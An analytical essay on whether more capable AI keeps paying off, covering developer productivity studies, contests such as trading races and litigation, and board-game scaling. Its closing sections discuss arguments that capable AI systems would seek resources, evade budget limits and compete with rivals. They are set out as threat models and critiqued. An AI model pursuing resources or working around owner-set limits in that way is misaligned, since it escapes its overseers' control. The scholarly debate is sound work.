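Output rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, but that includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using coworkers' output in the same months to remove shared trends. Their main estimate is a 46 per cent increase. Two statistical methods with stricter comparison groups give increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. They think these methods understate an effect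 that grows over time.

The effect grew from 1.51 times the earlier output after three months of use to 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. This is consistent with slow adoption, because people take time to learn a new tool. But the models were also improving, and the company's logs do not record which model each developer used. The researchers tried to estimate the effects of three Anthropic releases between September 2025 and February 2026, then tested the method on a date in August 2025, a month they treated as having no launch. That date appeared to matter as much as the three releases, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. The main estimate may also miss some of the benefit of better models, because an improvement that reached all developers in the same month would look like a shared trend.

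Output rose by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Perhaps the models could not yet handle old, tangled code well enough, in which case better models would help. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so He and colleagues can't be sure that age is the reason for the difference.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, but this measure would miss defects that take a year to appear. He and colleagues stress that none of their checks measures what the added code is worth.

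Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A bottleneck can produce such a gap. If coding takes 36 per cent of the work of a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and approval stay the same, releases rise by 30 per cent. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56 per cent from their original level. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, downloads did not rise to match. This may be because users already have the software they want, in which case even a system that sped up every step would have a limited effect. It may also be because new software takes time to find users.

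Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, turns the checking problem into a formula. With the number of engineers fixed, output is proportional to

T^β × e^(−λT)

where T is each engineer's monthly AI use in tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), β measures how much AI use helps, and λ measures how quickly checking its output wears people out. Output peaks when T equals β/λ. Montes de Oca's example uses β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008 per million tokens, so the peak is at 50 million tokens. An engineer who uses half as much still gets 93 per cent of the maximum output, and one who uses twice as much gets 88 per cent.

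These parameters are illustrative and the decline past the peak is assumed, so the model is not evidence that returns to AI are exhausted at any particular level. It does show how a company that no longer gains from using more AI could still gain from a more capable AI, because the useful amount can depend on the AI's ability. If the more capable AI needed half as much checking per token, λ would halve, the peak would move to 100 million tokens, and maximum output would rise by 32 per cent.

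Broader surveys are harder to interpret. In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. This could mean that the work is saturated, that companies which started this year have not seen results yet, that agents still fail too often, or that competition led companies to pass the savings on to customers. The share includes every company that sees an effect of any size, so it would stay flat even if the effect tripled at every company that already had one.

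Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes measuring the shape of the return directly by estimating how much of each Canadian firm's payroll, before ChatGPT came out, went to jobs that AI could do, and then checking whether productivity rose in proportion. If the gains flatten among firms that use AI more heavily, their tasks may be saturated or something else may be limiting the gains. If firms that adopt later gain less, the early adopters probably had the most to gain. If gains level off as a firm gets used to AI, the benefit is a one-time increase in productivity.

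Agyekum has so far tested the method only on data from 20,000 simulated firms, with diminishing returns built in. The method detected them but recovered only about 70 per cent of the true bend in the curve. Separating early from late adopters worked poorly where most firms already used AI. The results show that the method can find diminishing returns, but not whether real firms have them. Even with real data, it would measure how much AI a firm uses or could use, not how intelligent that AI is.

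Agyekum also reviews earlier experiments in writing, consulting and customer support, where AI helped less experienced workers most. One explanation is that AI brought novices up to the level of experts but helped the experts little. If so, either the experts were already doing the work about as well as anyone could, or the AI was no better than they were. The only way to find out which is to test a system clearly better than the experts. Agyekum and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers, so the larger gains for less experienced workers may not hold for newer tools or for software.

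### What buyers pay for

Buyers' choice of AI models could show whether greater ability is still worth paying for. If competent AI were enough for most work, customers would gradually switch to the cheapest adequate model as prices fell, but they would keep paying extra for the best if greater ability kept improving results.

The laboratories' revenue has grown very quickly. Sherwood News reported, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Reuters, relying on a single source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Customers evidently want a great deal of AI, but total revenue doesn't show whether they want more AI or better AI. Altman estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, customers who stuck to one level would have had to use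 more than 30 times as much AI to spend over three times as much. Customers who moved to each new model could have raised their spending with a far smaller increase in use.

Spending at the company that He and colleagues studied is similarly ambiguous. The company's bill for Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Each doubling of spending went with only about 13 per cent more pull requests, which looks like a steeply diminishing return. But if the extra spending caused the whole increase, it bought about 18 more pull requests a month at roughly $45 each. Few engineers could write one for that price, so if the extra code was useful, the company had good reason to keep spending. The developers did not pay for the tools themselves, and the logs do not record which models they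 chose, so we can't tell from these figures whether they would have settled for a cheaper model.

Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this choice in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. A model's market share is proportional to K^θ × e^(−p), where K is its capability, p is its price and θ is how much buyers care about capability. If two models cost the same and one is twice as capable, the more capable one gets two thirds of the market when θ is 1 and eight ninths when θ is 3. An estimate of θ from real purchases would be some of the best available evidence on the sufficiency claim, especially if it showed θ rising or falling as models improved.

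Zhang and Zhang also argue that lower prices lead software companies to build agents that reason for longer and use more tools, so total spending on AI can rise. This makes it harder to tell from revenue figures whether customers are buying more computing or a higher level of ability. A customer who lets a cheap model work on a problem ten times as long is buying more computing, but may get an answer that the model could not have reached quickly.

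Their paper assumes increasing returns and does not measure them. They set a parameter called γ to 1.3 to fit their view of how the industry works. With that value, ten times as much computing power and data produces about 20 times as much new AI capability. They reason, perhaps rightly, that a model's errors shrink more and more slowly as it grows, but that its usefulness jumps when it learns to write code or reason.

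The parameter also describes how laboratories turn computing power into capability. A separate equation describes how customers use that capability, and in it, doubling the capability of AI raises a customer's output by only about 32 per cent if its staff and software stay the same. If the total stock of capability grows in proportion to what the laboratories produce, ten times as much computing power and data multiplies the customer's output by about 3.3. The customer therefore gets diminishing returns, even though the model assumes increasing returns in the laboratory.

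Evidence that buyers pay more for the best models would not by itself refute the sufficiency claim. An accounting firm might pay extra because the cheaper model gets one invoice in fifty wrong and the better one only one in a thousand, while its human bookkeepers do better than both. The firm would be paying for ability that is still below human level. It would be stronger evidence against the claim if customers whose AI already did a job as well as the best people could still paid more for the next model.

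## Work where being better than a rival is what pays

If an accountant fills in a tax return correctly, a more brilliant accountant could not improve on it. But an adviser who tries to lower the client's tax bill faces inspectors employed to challenge the result, and a scheme that worked last year may fail this year if the tax office hires better ones. The dispute over the bill is a contest, an activity in which the reward depends on doing better than rivals. Traders, litigants and the people who defend computer networks also work in contests.

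In the threshold model, ability above a task's required level is worth nothing. In a contest, the required level rises whenever the opponent improves. A client whose lawyer is much better than the other side's has an advantage, even if both lawyers are better than any alive today. If the other side then hires someone equally good, the advantage disappears and both clients have larger bills. More ability can therefore still be valuable to whoever buys it after it has stopped being valuable to society.

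### Tullock's model

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such rivalry. Each rival puts in effort it cannot recover, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) contrasts this with contests in which the greatest effort always wins.

The model works like a raffle with a $100 prize and $1 tickets. Suppose the players have bought T tickets in total. One more ticket adds about 1/T to a player's chance of winning, but it also slightly devalues the tickets that player already holds. The net increase is the rivals' share of the tickets divided by T. A player keeps buying until the last $1 ticket adds only $1 to the expected winnings:

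100 × (rivals' share of the tickets) / T = 1

With two equal players, each player's rival holds half the tickets, so total spending, T, is $50 and each player spends $25. With ten, each player's rivals hold nine tenths of the tickets, so T is $90 and each player spends $9. The prize is still $100, so a player's average profit falls from $25 to $1.

Two rivals would both do better if they agreed to halve their spending to $12.50 each. Each would still win half the time, and the average profit would be $37.50. But if one spends $12.50, the other does best by spending about $23, which raises its average profit to nearly $42. The agreement will probably fail unless someone enforces it.

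Greater ability makes each dollar of effort more effective. The table shows what happens if a new system makes each dollar ten times as effective.

| Who has the new system | Each rival spends | First rival's chance of winning | First rival's average profit | Second rival's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $25.00 | 50% | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| First rival only | $8.30 | 91% | $82.60 | $0.80 |
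| Both | $25.00 | 50% | $25.00 | $25.00 |

The first rival gains almost $58 by being the only one with the system, and the second then gains about $24 by getting it too. If the system costs $20, both will buy it, and each will make a profit of $5 instead of $25.

Cheaper work doesn't save equal rivals any money either. If the price of legal work falls tenfold for both sides in this model, each still spends $25 and buys ten times as much of it. A company with a fixed number of invoices to process would keep the savings from the same price drop.

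### The speed race in financial trading

Part of financial trading is very close to this model, because machines compete for profits that their speed does not increase. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago, the prices of funds that track the same index should rise too. For a moment, some traders are still offering to sell at the old price, and whoever reaches them first can buy cheaply. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute this race to the way exchanges handle orders, one at a time as they arrive. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, one order gets there first and takes the profit.

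Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade, between the futures and a fund, was worth about $75 million a year. Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that the typical opportunity's duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7 over the period Budish and colleagues studied. The profit on each opportunity hardly changed, so the race mainly raised the speed needed to win. To gain that speed, firms paid for microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware and even space on the roofs of exchanges.

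Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later measured the cost much more broadly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using the London Stock Exchange's complete message records. Unlike ordinary market records, these include orders that fail, so they show who lost a race as well as who won. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes the sample as 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015.

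Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth only about £2. However, races made up 22 per cent of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about £50 for every £1 million they trade, and that ending them would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper for investors. Extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, the racers' winnings come to around $5 billion a year. That figure uses data from 2015 and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It also doesn't measure how much the racers spend to win.

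Automation made trading much cheaper for investors, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Trading firms then went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and billionths. They kept making their machines faster because their rivals did, long after investors had received most of the benefit.

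This is weaker evidence about superhuman intelligence, because the opportunities are so obvious that speed, which is a form of quantity, decides who gets them. A simple program would beat a brilliant system that had a slower connection.

### Whether rules can end a race

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, for example, and then process them together at a single price. A firm that was 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would gain from its speed only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. If several firms saw the news before the auction, they would have to outbid one another, so most of the profit would go to the trader whose offer was out of date.

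Batch auctions would remove most of the reward for tiny advantages in speed. But exchanges make money by selling data and speed, according to *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a16z crypto's presentation of a talk by Budish, so they have a reason to resist the auctions. Regulators in several countries have investigated high-speed trading but have not broadly agreed on what to do. Even if every exchange adopted batch auctions, traders would still compete to work out what a company is worth before others do. That competition would reward greater ability, so ending the race for speed could make superhuman intelligence more valuable to traders.

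Lawsuits are harder to redesign. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that if AI makes both sides' lawyers more productive, each side will need more and better legal work to get the same result. They compare this to discovery, the process before an American trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents. When companies' records became digital, digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but there were also far more documents to search. Lawyers can ask for more than they need to burden the other side, or bury the useful documents among thousands of irrelevant ones.

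A group of America's largest companies reported that their average litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. Many other things changed in those years, and Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence on digitisation's effects is thin. Courts limit document requests to what is proportionate to the case. But if AI makes each document cheaper to check, judges may allow larger requests, and the total cost could stay the same. A fixed limit on the number of documents would better restrain the competition between the two sides, but it could leave out evidence that matters.

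Rules can't stop criminals from attacking networks as skilfully as they can, but defenders can remove the flaws that attackers exploit. Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker exploit a program that has no such flaws, so removing them turns part of the contest into a task with a fixed standard. This is much easier for a small program than for a whole company, where an attacker can also trick the staff.

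### From saturation to contests

If the sufficiency claim is right about work with fixed standards, bookkeepers would stop paying for more intelligent systems once theirs were good enough. Litigants, traders and network defenders would keep paying, because their results depend on outperforming rivals. Demand for superhuman ability would then shift towards competitive work, and the machines on each side would need more computing power because the other side's machines had more.

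Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, makes a similar argument about human work in *Capitalism in the age of robots* (2018). He imagines 100 farmers who become twice as productive, so that 50 can grow the same amount of food. Of the other 50, half become criminals and half become police. All 100 still work, but they have no more food than before. Turner expects automation to push a growing share of work into such zero-sum activities, in which one side's gain is another's loss, unless people choose more leisure. He writes that, in legal research, there may be "literally no limit to how much processing power lawyers will use".

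Rivals will usually pay only so much for an advantage over each other. In Tullock's basic model of a contest, their total spending never exceeds the prize, however many of them compete. If computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more of it, but contests can't absorb an ever-growing share of an economy unless the prizes grow too.

In some versions of the model, rivals can spend more than the prize is worth. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points out that Tullock himself found such cases. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that if costs rise with the square of effort, rivals spend less than the prize when it is small but can spend more when it is large. People who expect to lose money can normally stay out of such contests, but a company that has been sued or whose network is under attack cannot.

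How much the shift would matter also depends on what share of the economy consists of contests, and the available figures are poor. In *The Zero-Sum Economy*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Turner acknowledges that this share is inherently difficult to measure and offers two rough indicators for the United States. Management and administrative functions account for 17.6 per cent of jobs and 30 per cent of pay, and finance and business services employ 18 per cent of workers, up from 13.2 per cent in 1992 according to an article on the World Economic Forum website (2017).

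Neither indicator measures contests directly. The figure for finance and business services includes a bank clerk who processes loan payments, although that work has a fixed standard. It leaves out a car manufacturer's tax accountants and a school's efforts to get its pupils better grades than pupils at other schools. Contests clearly make up more than a trivial share of the economy, but these indicators can't show whether that share is 5 per cent or 25.

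Even if contest prizes made up a modest share of the economy, they could support a lot of computing. If they were worth 10 per cent of output and every contest had two equal rivals, Tullock's model implies that the rivals would together spend 5 per cent of output trying to win. Some of that would go on lawyers, offices and advertising rather than computers.

### When rivalry improves products

Some contests benefit people who aren't in them. One way to identify these is to ask who else would lose if both sides halved their efforts. Investors would hardly notice if high-speed traders did so. But if two battery manufacturers competing for the same customers halved their research, drivers would wait longer for cheaper electric cars.

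Many activities are partly useful in themselves and partly a way to beat rivals. A university education can teach useful skills, but it also signals to employers that a graduate was good enough to get in, and only the skills can increase for everyone at once. More legal work might help courts reach the right answer more often, but Curl and colleagues doubt that this always justifies the cost, because lawyers also win settlements by making a case expensive for the other side.

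Rivalry can also produce useful improvements, which complicates the inference that saturation shifts demand for ability toward contests. If superhuman research still makes batteries noticeably better, battery design has not saturated, and the demand for ability there comes from ordinary usefulness as well as rivalry. The inference applies most clearly to products that can hardly get any better. Turner expects firms that make such products to put more effort into brands, and he sees no reason to think that the fashions of 2050 will make people happier than those of 2018.

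### Diminishing returns in games

Greater ability can also have diminishing returns within a contest. Chess programs play better when they search more positions before each move, but most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Extra search therefore helps little when both programs already make almost no mistakes.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the effect of computing power by training about 200 programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He chose Hex over chess because its rules are simpler and its board is easy to resize. A program trained with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a much simpler game gives the same result. If each player draws as many random numbers as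 it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. This is Tullock's raffle, with computing power in place of tickets.

Gains shrink quickly against an opponent that stays the same. Under the two-thirds rule, a program that starts equal to its opponent wins 50 per cent of games, then 67 per cent with twice the computing power, 80 per cent with four times and 89 per cent with eight times. Each doubling takes more computing power than the last and adds less. But if the opponent also doubles its computing power, the two are equal again, and the program's next doubling again adds 17 percentage points. The win rate depends only on the ratio of the rivals' computing power, so diminishing returns against a fixed opponent need not slow a race between equals.

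The exact relationship varies between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that computing power mattered less in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game. They also calculated that it mattered somewhat more in Hex than the two-thirds rule suggests. Their formula is a more general version of Tullock's, in which each side's effort is raised to some power before the comparison. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports at least partly similar patterns for larger programs playing checkers and Oware.

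The size of that power, or exponent, determines how much rivals spend. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the average profit in the general version of Tullock's contest. The last column below is calculated from that result for two equal rivals and a $100 prize.

| Game | Exponent | Chance of winning with twice the computing power | Chance with ten times | Total spending if a $100 contest worked this way |
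|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | $27.50 |
| Tullock's basic model | 1 | 67% | 91% | $50.00 |
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% | $65.00 |

With an exponent of 2 or more, the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average. Contests in which a small advantage nearly always wins, such as the trading race, are therefore the most wasteful. Lawsuits could have a lower exponent, because judges and juries are unpredictable, but we can't work it out from board games.

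All of these gains stop at perfect play. Neumann and Gros found that their Connect Four programs improved steadily until they were almost as good as a perfect player, after which making them larger didn't help. In Hex, each extra cell of board width multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. The largest board in the experiments was nine cells wide and took one graphics card a little under three hours. At the same rate, a board eleven cells wide would take 49 times as much computing power.

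When Andy Jones let a trained Hex program search more positions before each move, its play improved a good deal but then also levelled off. Ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much of this search. This affects how much hardware a contest uses, because a law firm could train a system once and use copies of it in thousands of cases, but it would have to pay for extra search in each one.

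The benefit of extra ability probably varies as much between real contests as it does between large and small boards. A superhuman lawyer would find little to add in a dispute over an unpaid invoice with a signed contract and proof of delivery, but may find a great deal in a patent case that depends on thousands of technical documents. In such a case, neither side can safely assume that last year's level of ability is still enough.

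## Why capable systems would seek physical resources

A law firm fighting a patent case buys more computing because the opposing firm has. An older argument for resource competition does not depend on lawsuits or markets. Its premises are that superintelligent systems will pursue goals and that more matter and energy help with most goals. If nothing makes these systems stop gathering resources, and several of them share a limited supply, they will compete for it.

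### From goals to resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy available to do work. His standard example is a robot built only to play chess. Such a robot could, for instance, use money to buy extra processors and use the processors to search more moves.

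*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, argues that such systems have a reason to acquire resources early, because they can use them for longer and keep others from using them. If a district has one grid connection left, a system that will need it in three years has a reason to buy it now.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might do nothing but calculate digits of pi. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an appetite. Most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they do so because the trouble from not filing would interfere with everything else they want.

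Bostrom expects capable systems to seek enormous amounts of physical resources. A system could use extra resources to run faster, keep back-ups and build defences. If it could make space probes that copy themselves, it could settle much of the observable universe with one successful launch, so even a small benefit from the extra resources would make the launch worthwhile.

### Systems with no goals of their own

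Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal, so his argument assumes that such systems have goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why an intelligent machine would need desires at all, when most technology works without them. Drexler's translation service, for example, has no plan that a second data centre would help it carry out, however good its translations become.

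Omohundro thinks competition pushes agents towards consistent goals. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $100 for each move to a city it prefers. Three moves cost it $300 and bring it back to where it started. Other agents can make money from such preferences, which gives the agent a reason to make them consistent. This explains how an agent with inconsistent preferences might come to have consistent ones, but not how a translation service would acquire any preferences. Bostrom adds that an agent loses little by staying inconsistent if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit it.

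People are a more likely source of goals. A company can put the same translation model inside an agent that runs a whole translation business, and tell the agent to maximize profit. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents already develop subgoals of their own when people give them tasks. Their "resource constraint thesis" is that money, energy and especially computing power are essential to an agent whatever its goal, since no AI can run without computing power. Every agent does need some computing power, but that doesn't mean it always has a use for more.

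### A formal model of resource use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave a mathematical version of the informal argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent's score is the sum of its scores for the regions' final states, and it always follows a strategy that maximizes this total. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score.

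A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that may need some resources to begin with but has no lasting cost. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make and later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about such opportunities:

1. If a cheap lunch in a region fits alongside one of the agent's best strategies, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then at least one best strategy takes resources from it.
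2. If those resources would let the agent reach a higher score than it could without them, every best strategy takes them.
3. This remains true of a region the agent cares about, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

A toy universe illustrates the theorems. Each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back uses one unit. Suppose people live in region h, which reads 1010, and the only other region reads 0000. The agent scores one point for each 1 in the other region and nothing for region h. If it leaves h alone, it has to burn two bits of the other region to change the remaining two to 1s, and it scores 2. If it burns all four bits in h, it can change all four bits in the other region to 1s and score 4.

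Giving the agent some concern for region h may not protect the people there. Suppose h starts as 1010 and they want it to stay that way. If each 1 in h is worth a quarter of a point to the agent, it still burns everything, because keeping the two 1s would save half a point but lose a whole point elsewhere. If each 1 is worth two points, the agent changes h to 1111, which the people don't want either.

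The theorems depend on the resources being useful. If the other region had read 1111 from the start, the agent would already have its maximum score, and the second theorem would not apply. The first would still allow the agent to burn region h, since doing so would not lower its score, but the agent would have no reason to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have therefore proved that an ideal agent takes resources it can get with little loss when they would raise its score. How often they would raise it depends on the agent's goals and can't be derived from the mathematics.

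The model also implies that an agent would take energy from both Earth and space unless collecting the Earth's supply took more resources than it was worth. The far larger supply in space is therefore not enough reason to expect machines to leave the Earth alone, as some people do. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours. The same reasoning suggests that machine systems would compete for convenient power on Earth even if the solar system had plenty for all of them.

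Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is close to omniscient and that their model is not suited to working out when a more limited system would start behaving this way. The model includes other agents only by assuming that the first agent can predict their actions, so it isn't a model of competition.

### Goals that a finite budget satisfies

Whether a system ever has enough resources depends on exactly what its goal is. Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could stop after making them, but if it tries to make success as likely as possible, it could keep checking the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system has no reason to stop unless another action would serve its goal better.

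Suppose that after the first megawatt-hour of testing, there is a 40 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and that doubling the total electricity used halves this risk. Eight megawatt-hours bring it down to 5 per cent. A system that needs only 95 per cent certainty stops there. One that maximises certainty still gains from a ninth megawatt-hour, which lowers the risk to 4.4 per cent, and it never stops testing if electricity is free.

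But electricity usually has a price, so even a system that values every reduction in risk stops buying electricity when the next reduction is worth less than it costs. The table shows how many megawatt-hours the system buys at an assumed price of $100 each. In the second row, the risk also starts at 40 per cent, but each additional megawatt-hour halves it.

| How the risk falls | 95 per cent is enough | Success is worth $1 million | Success is worth $1 trillion |
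|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of the total halves it | 8 | 63 | about 63,000 |
| Each extra megawatt-hour halves it | 4 | 12 | 32 |

Making success a million times as valuable raises electricity use a thousandfold in the first row, but only from 12 megawatt-hours to 32 in the second. A goal that is never completely satisfied can therefore lead to modest consumption if extra resources remove the risk quickly. Consumption becomes very large only if the risk falls slowly and either the stakes are very high or resources are very cheap. Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to fall radically as technology matures, but several systems bidding for the same power may raise its price.

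Asking for 95 per cent certainty doesn't guarantee modest behaviour either, because a system that accepts any plan above the threshold might pick a wasteful one. If 90 of the 100 plans that reach 95 per cent involve taking over a spare data centre, and the system picks at random, it will probably take one over. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, powerful system to pursue the goal would also meet the threshold. The designers would need to ask for low resource use as well as success.

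An owner could instead give the system a fixed budget. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to try to work around barriers to changing its own code, and the same reasoning would apply to a budget. But a system that needs only 8 megawatt-hours has no reason to work around a limit of 10.

### What rational choice implies

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent will have desires. He distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to go and get them, two claims that people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to gather resources.

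To test the second claim, Gallow supposes that the agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so half of all possible desires favour building a power station over not building one. With three options, the agent has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each.

He does find three biases in what such an agent would choose. It is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. It also favours acts that leave it more choices later, and this third bias comes closest to seeking resources. Suppose a game offers five different prizes, one a day, and ends when the agent takes one. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the five, there is a four in five chance that it will pass up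 the first day's prize and wait.

Gallow denies that this is a bias towards power or survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because it can lead to many further choices, while the safe option leads to none.

The example shows that having more choices differs from having more resources, but in ordinary cases the two often go together. A company with spare generating capacity can do more next year than one without it, and it doesn't have to risk death to get that capacity. The bias Gallow finds should therefore favour gathering resources when they keep their value and take little effort or risk to get. His single-choice examples are a poor test of this, because the argument for gathering resources is that they put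 an agent in a better position later.

The assumption of random desires matters even more. It implies that an agent that likes a world with 1,000 new houses is no more likely than any other agent to like a world with 1,001. A construction company that sets a goal for its system will usually value the extra house, which takes timber, land and energy. For goals like that, resources help far more reliably than Gallow's result suggests. He thinks it fair to expect that training a system for a task would make it more likely to want that task done. He concludes that people need to study what desires, if any, future systems will have.

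In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad groups Benson-Tilsen and Soares's work with other theorems about whether agents would seek power, and sets out five challenges that many of these theorems face. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the fear of AI disempowering humanity rests on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that no leading defence establishes a strong enough version.

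Machine systems could compete for resources without any of them trying to control anything. A hundred systems that each buy a moderate amount of electricity could raise its price for everyone. The competition claim could therefore be true even if Thorstad is right about disempowerment.

### Several systems and one supply

Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals. For agents competing with others of similar power, he says gathering resources may not be worthwhile, for instance because earlier arrivals have already taken everything within reach. He adds that strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. The claim that machine systems would compete for resources is about agents with rivals, so his conclusion doesn't automatically support it.

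Rivals can make a satiable goal much harder to satisfy, and might also reduce what each system can get. Suppose two systems each need a 95 per cent chance of keeping their own data centre if the other tries to take it. If the chances work as in Tullock's raffle, each system has to put in 19 times as much effort as the other, which is impossible for both at once. Each therefore has a reason to keep adding defences, although it would need very little defence if the other did not exist. An enforceable agreement not to attack would remove that reason.

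Two machine systems that run on similar chips need the same electricity and the same factories, so they could come into conflict with each other even if they had no reason to compete with people. Some people doubt that a machine far more intelligent than humans would want the things humans need, just as humans rarely compete with ants. That doubt is reasonable, but it mainly concerns conflict between machines and people.

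Competition also depends on how many separate systems there are. A million copies that share one goal have no reason to compete with each other, because each gains when another succeeds, but a million copies working for a thousand companies with conflicting goals could act as a thousand rivals. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents are hard to count because they can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and a cluster of them may share a goal or have several that conflict.

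### Selection

Competition could also produce systems that seek more resources, even if nobody built them to do so and none of them reasoned its way to that goal. AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Dan Hendrycks both argue that selection would favour systems that gather more resources, because those systems would be copied and improved more. Hinton expects the system that can take the most resources to become the most intelligent, and he expects competition to favour more aggressive systems.

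Suppose AI systems manage 100 companies that start with equal amounts of computing power. Ninety-nine of them pay part of their profits to their owners, and their computing power grows by half each year. One puts all its profits into new hardware and doubles its computing power each year. That company has about half of the total after 16 years and about 99 per cent after 32. The system that reinvests the most then controls nearly all the computing power, even though none of the systems has changed its behaviour.

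Selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. Deployed AI systems vary because companies sell different models and customers give them different instructions. But all copies of a model start out identical, so there are far fewer variants than copies.

Inheritance is weaker in machine systems than in animals, because developers can notice a tendency they dislike and train the next model to lack it. Traits can still carry over when developers reuse methods and data from successful models, or when a customer copies the instructions of an agent that worked well.

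Models also differ in success, since a popular model earns money that pays for more chips. But models become popular mostly by being useful to customers, not by gathering resources for themselves. Wheat covers a vast area of land because people plant it. Farmers selected plants that hold their grain until harvest, which makes wheat worse at spreading without human help. Similarly, customers could fill the world's data centres with systems that never try to acquire anything.

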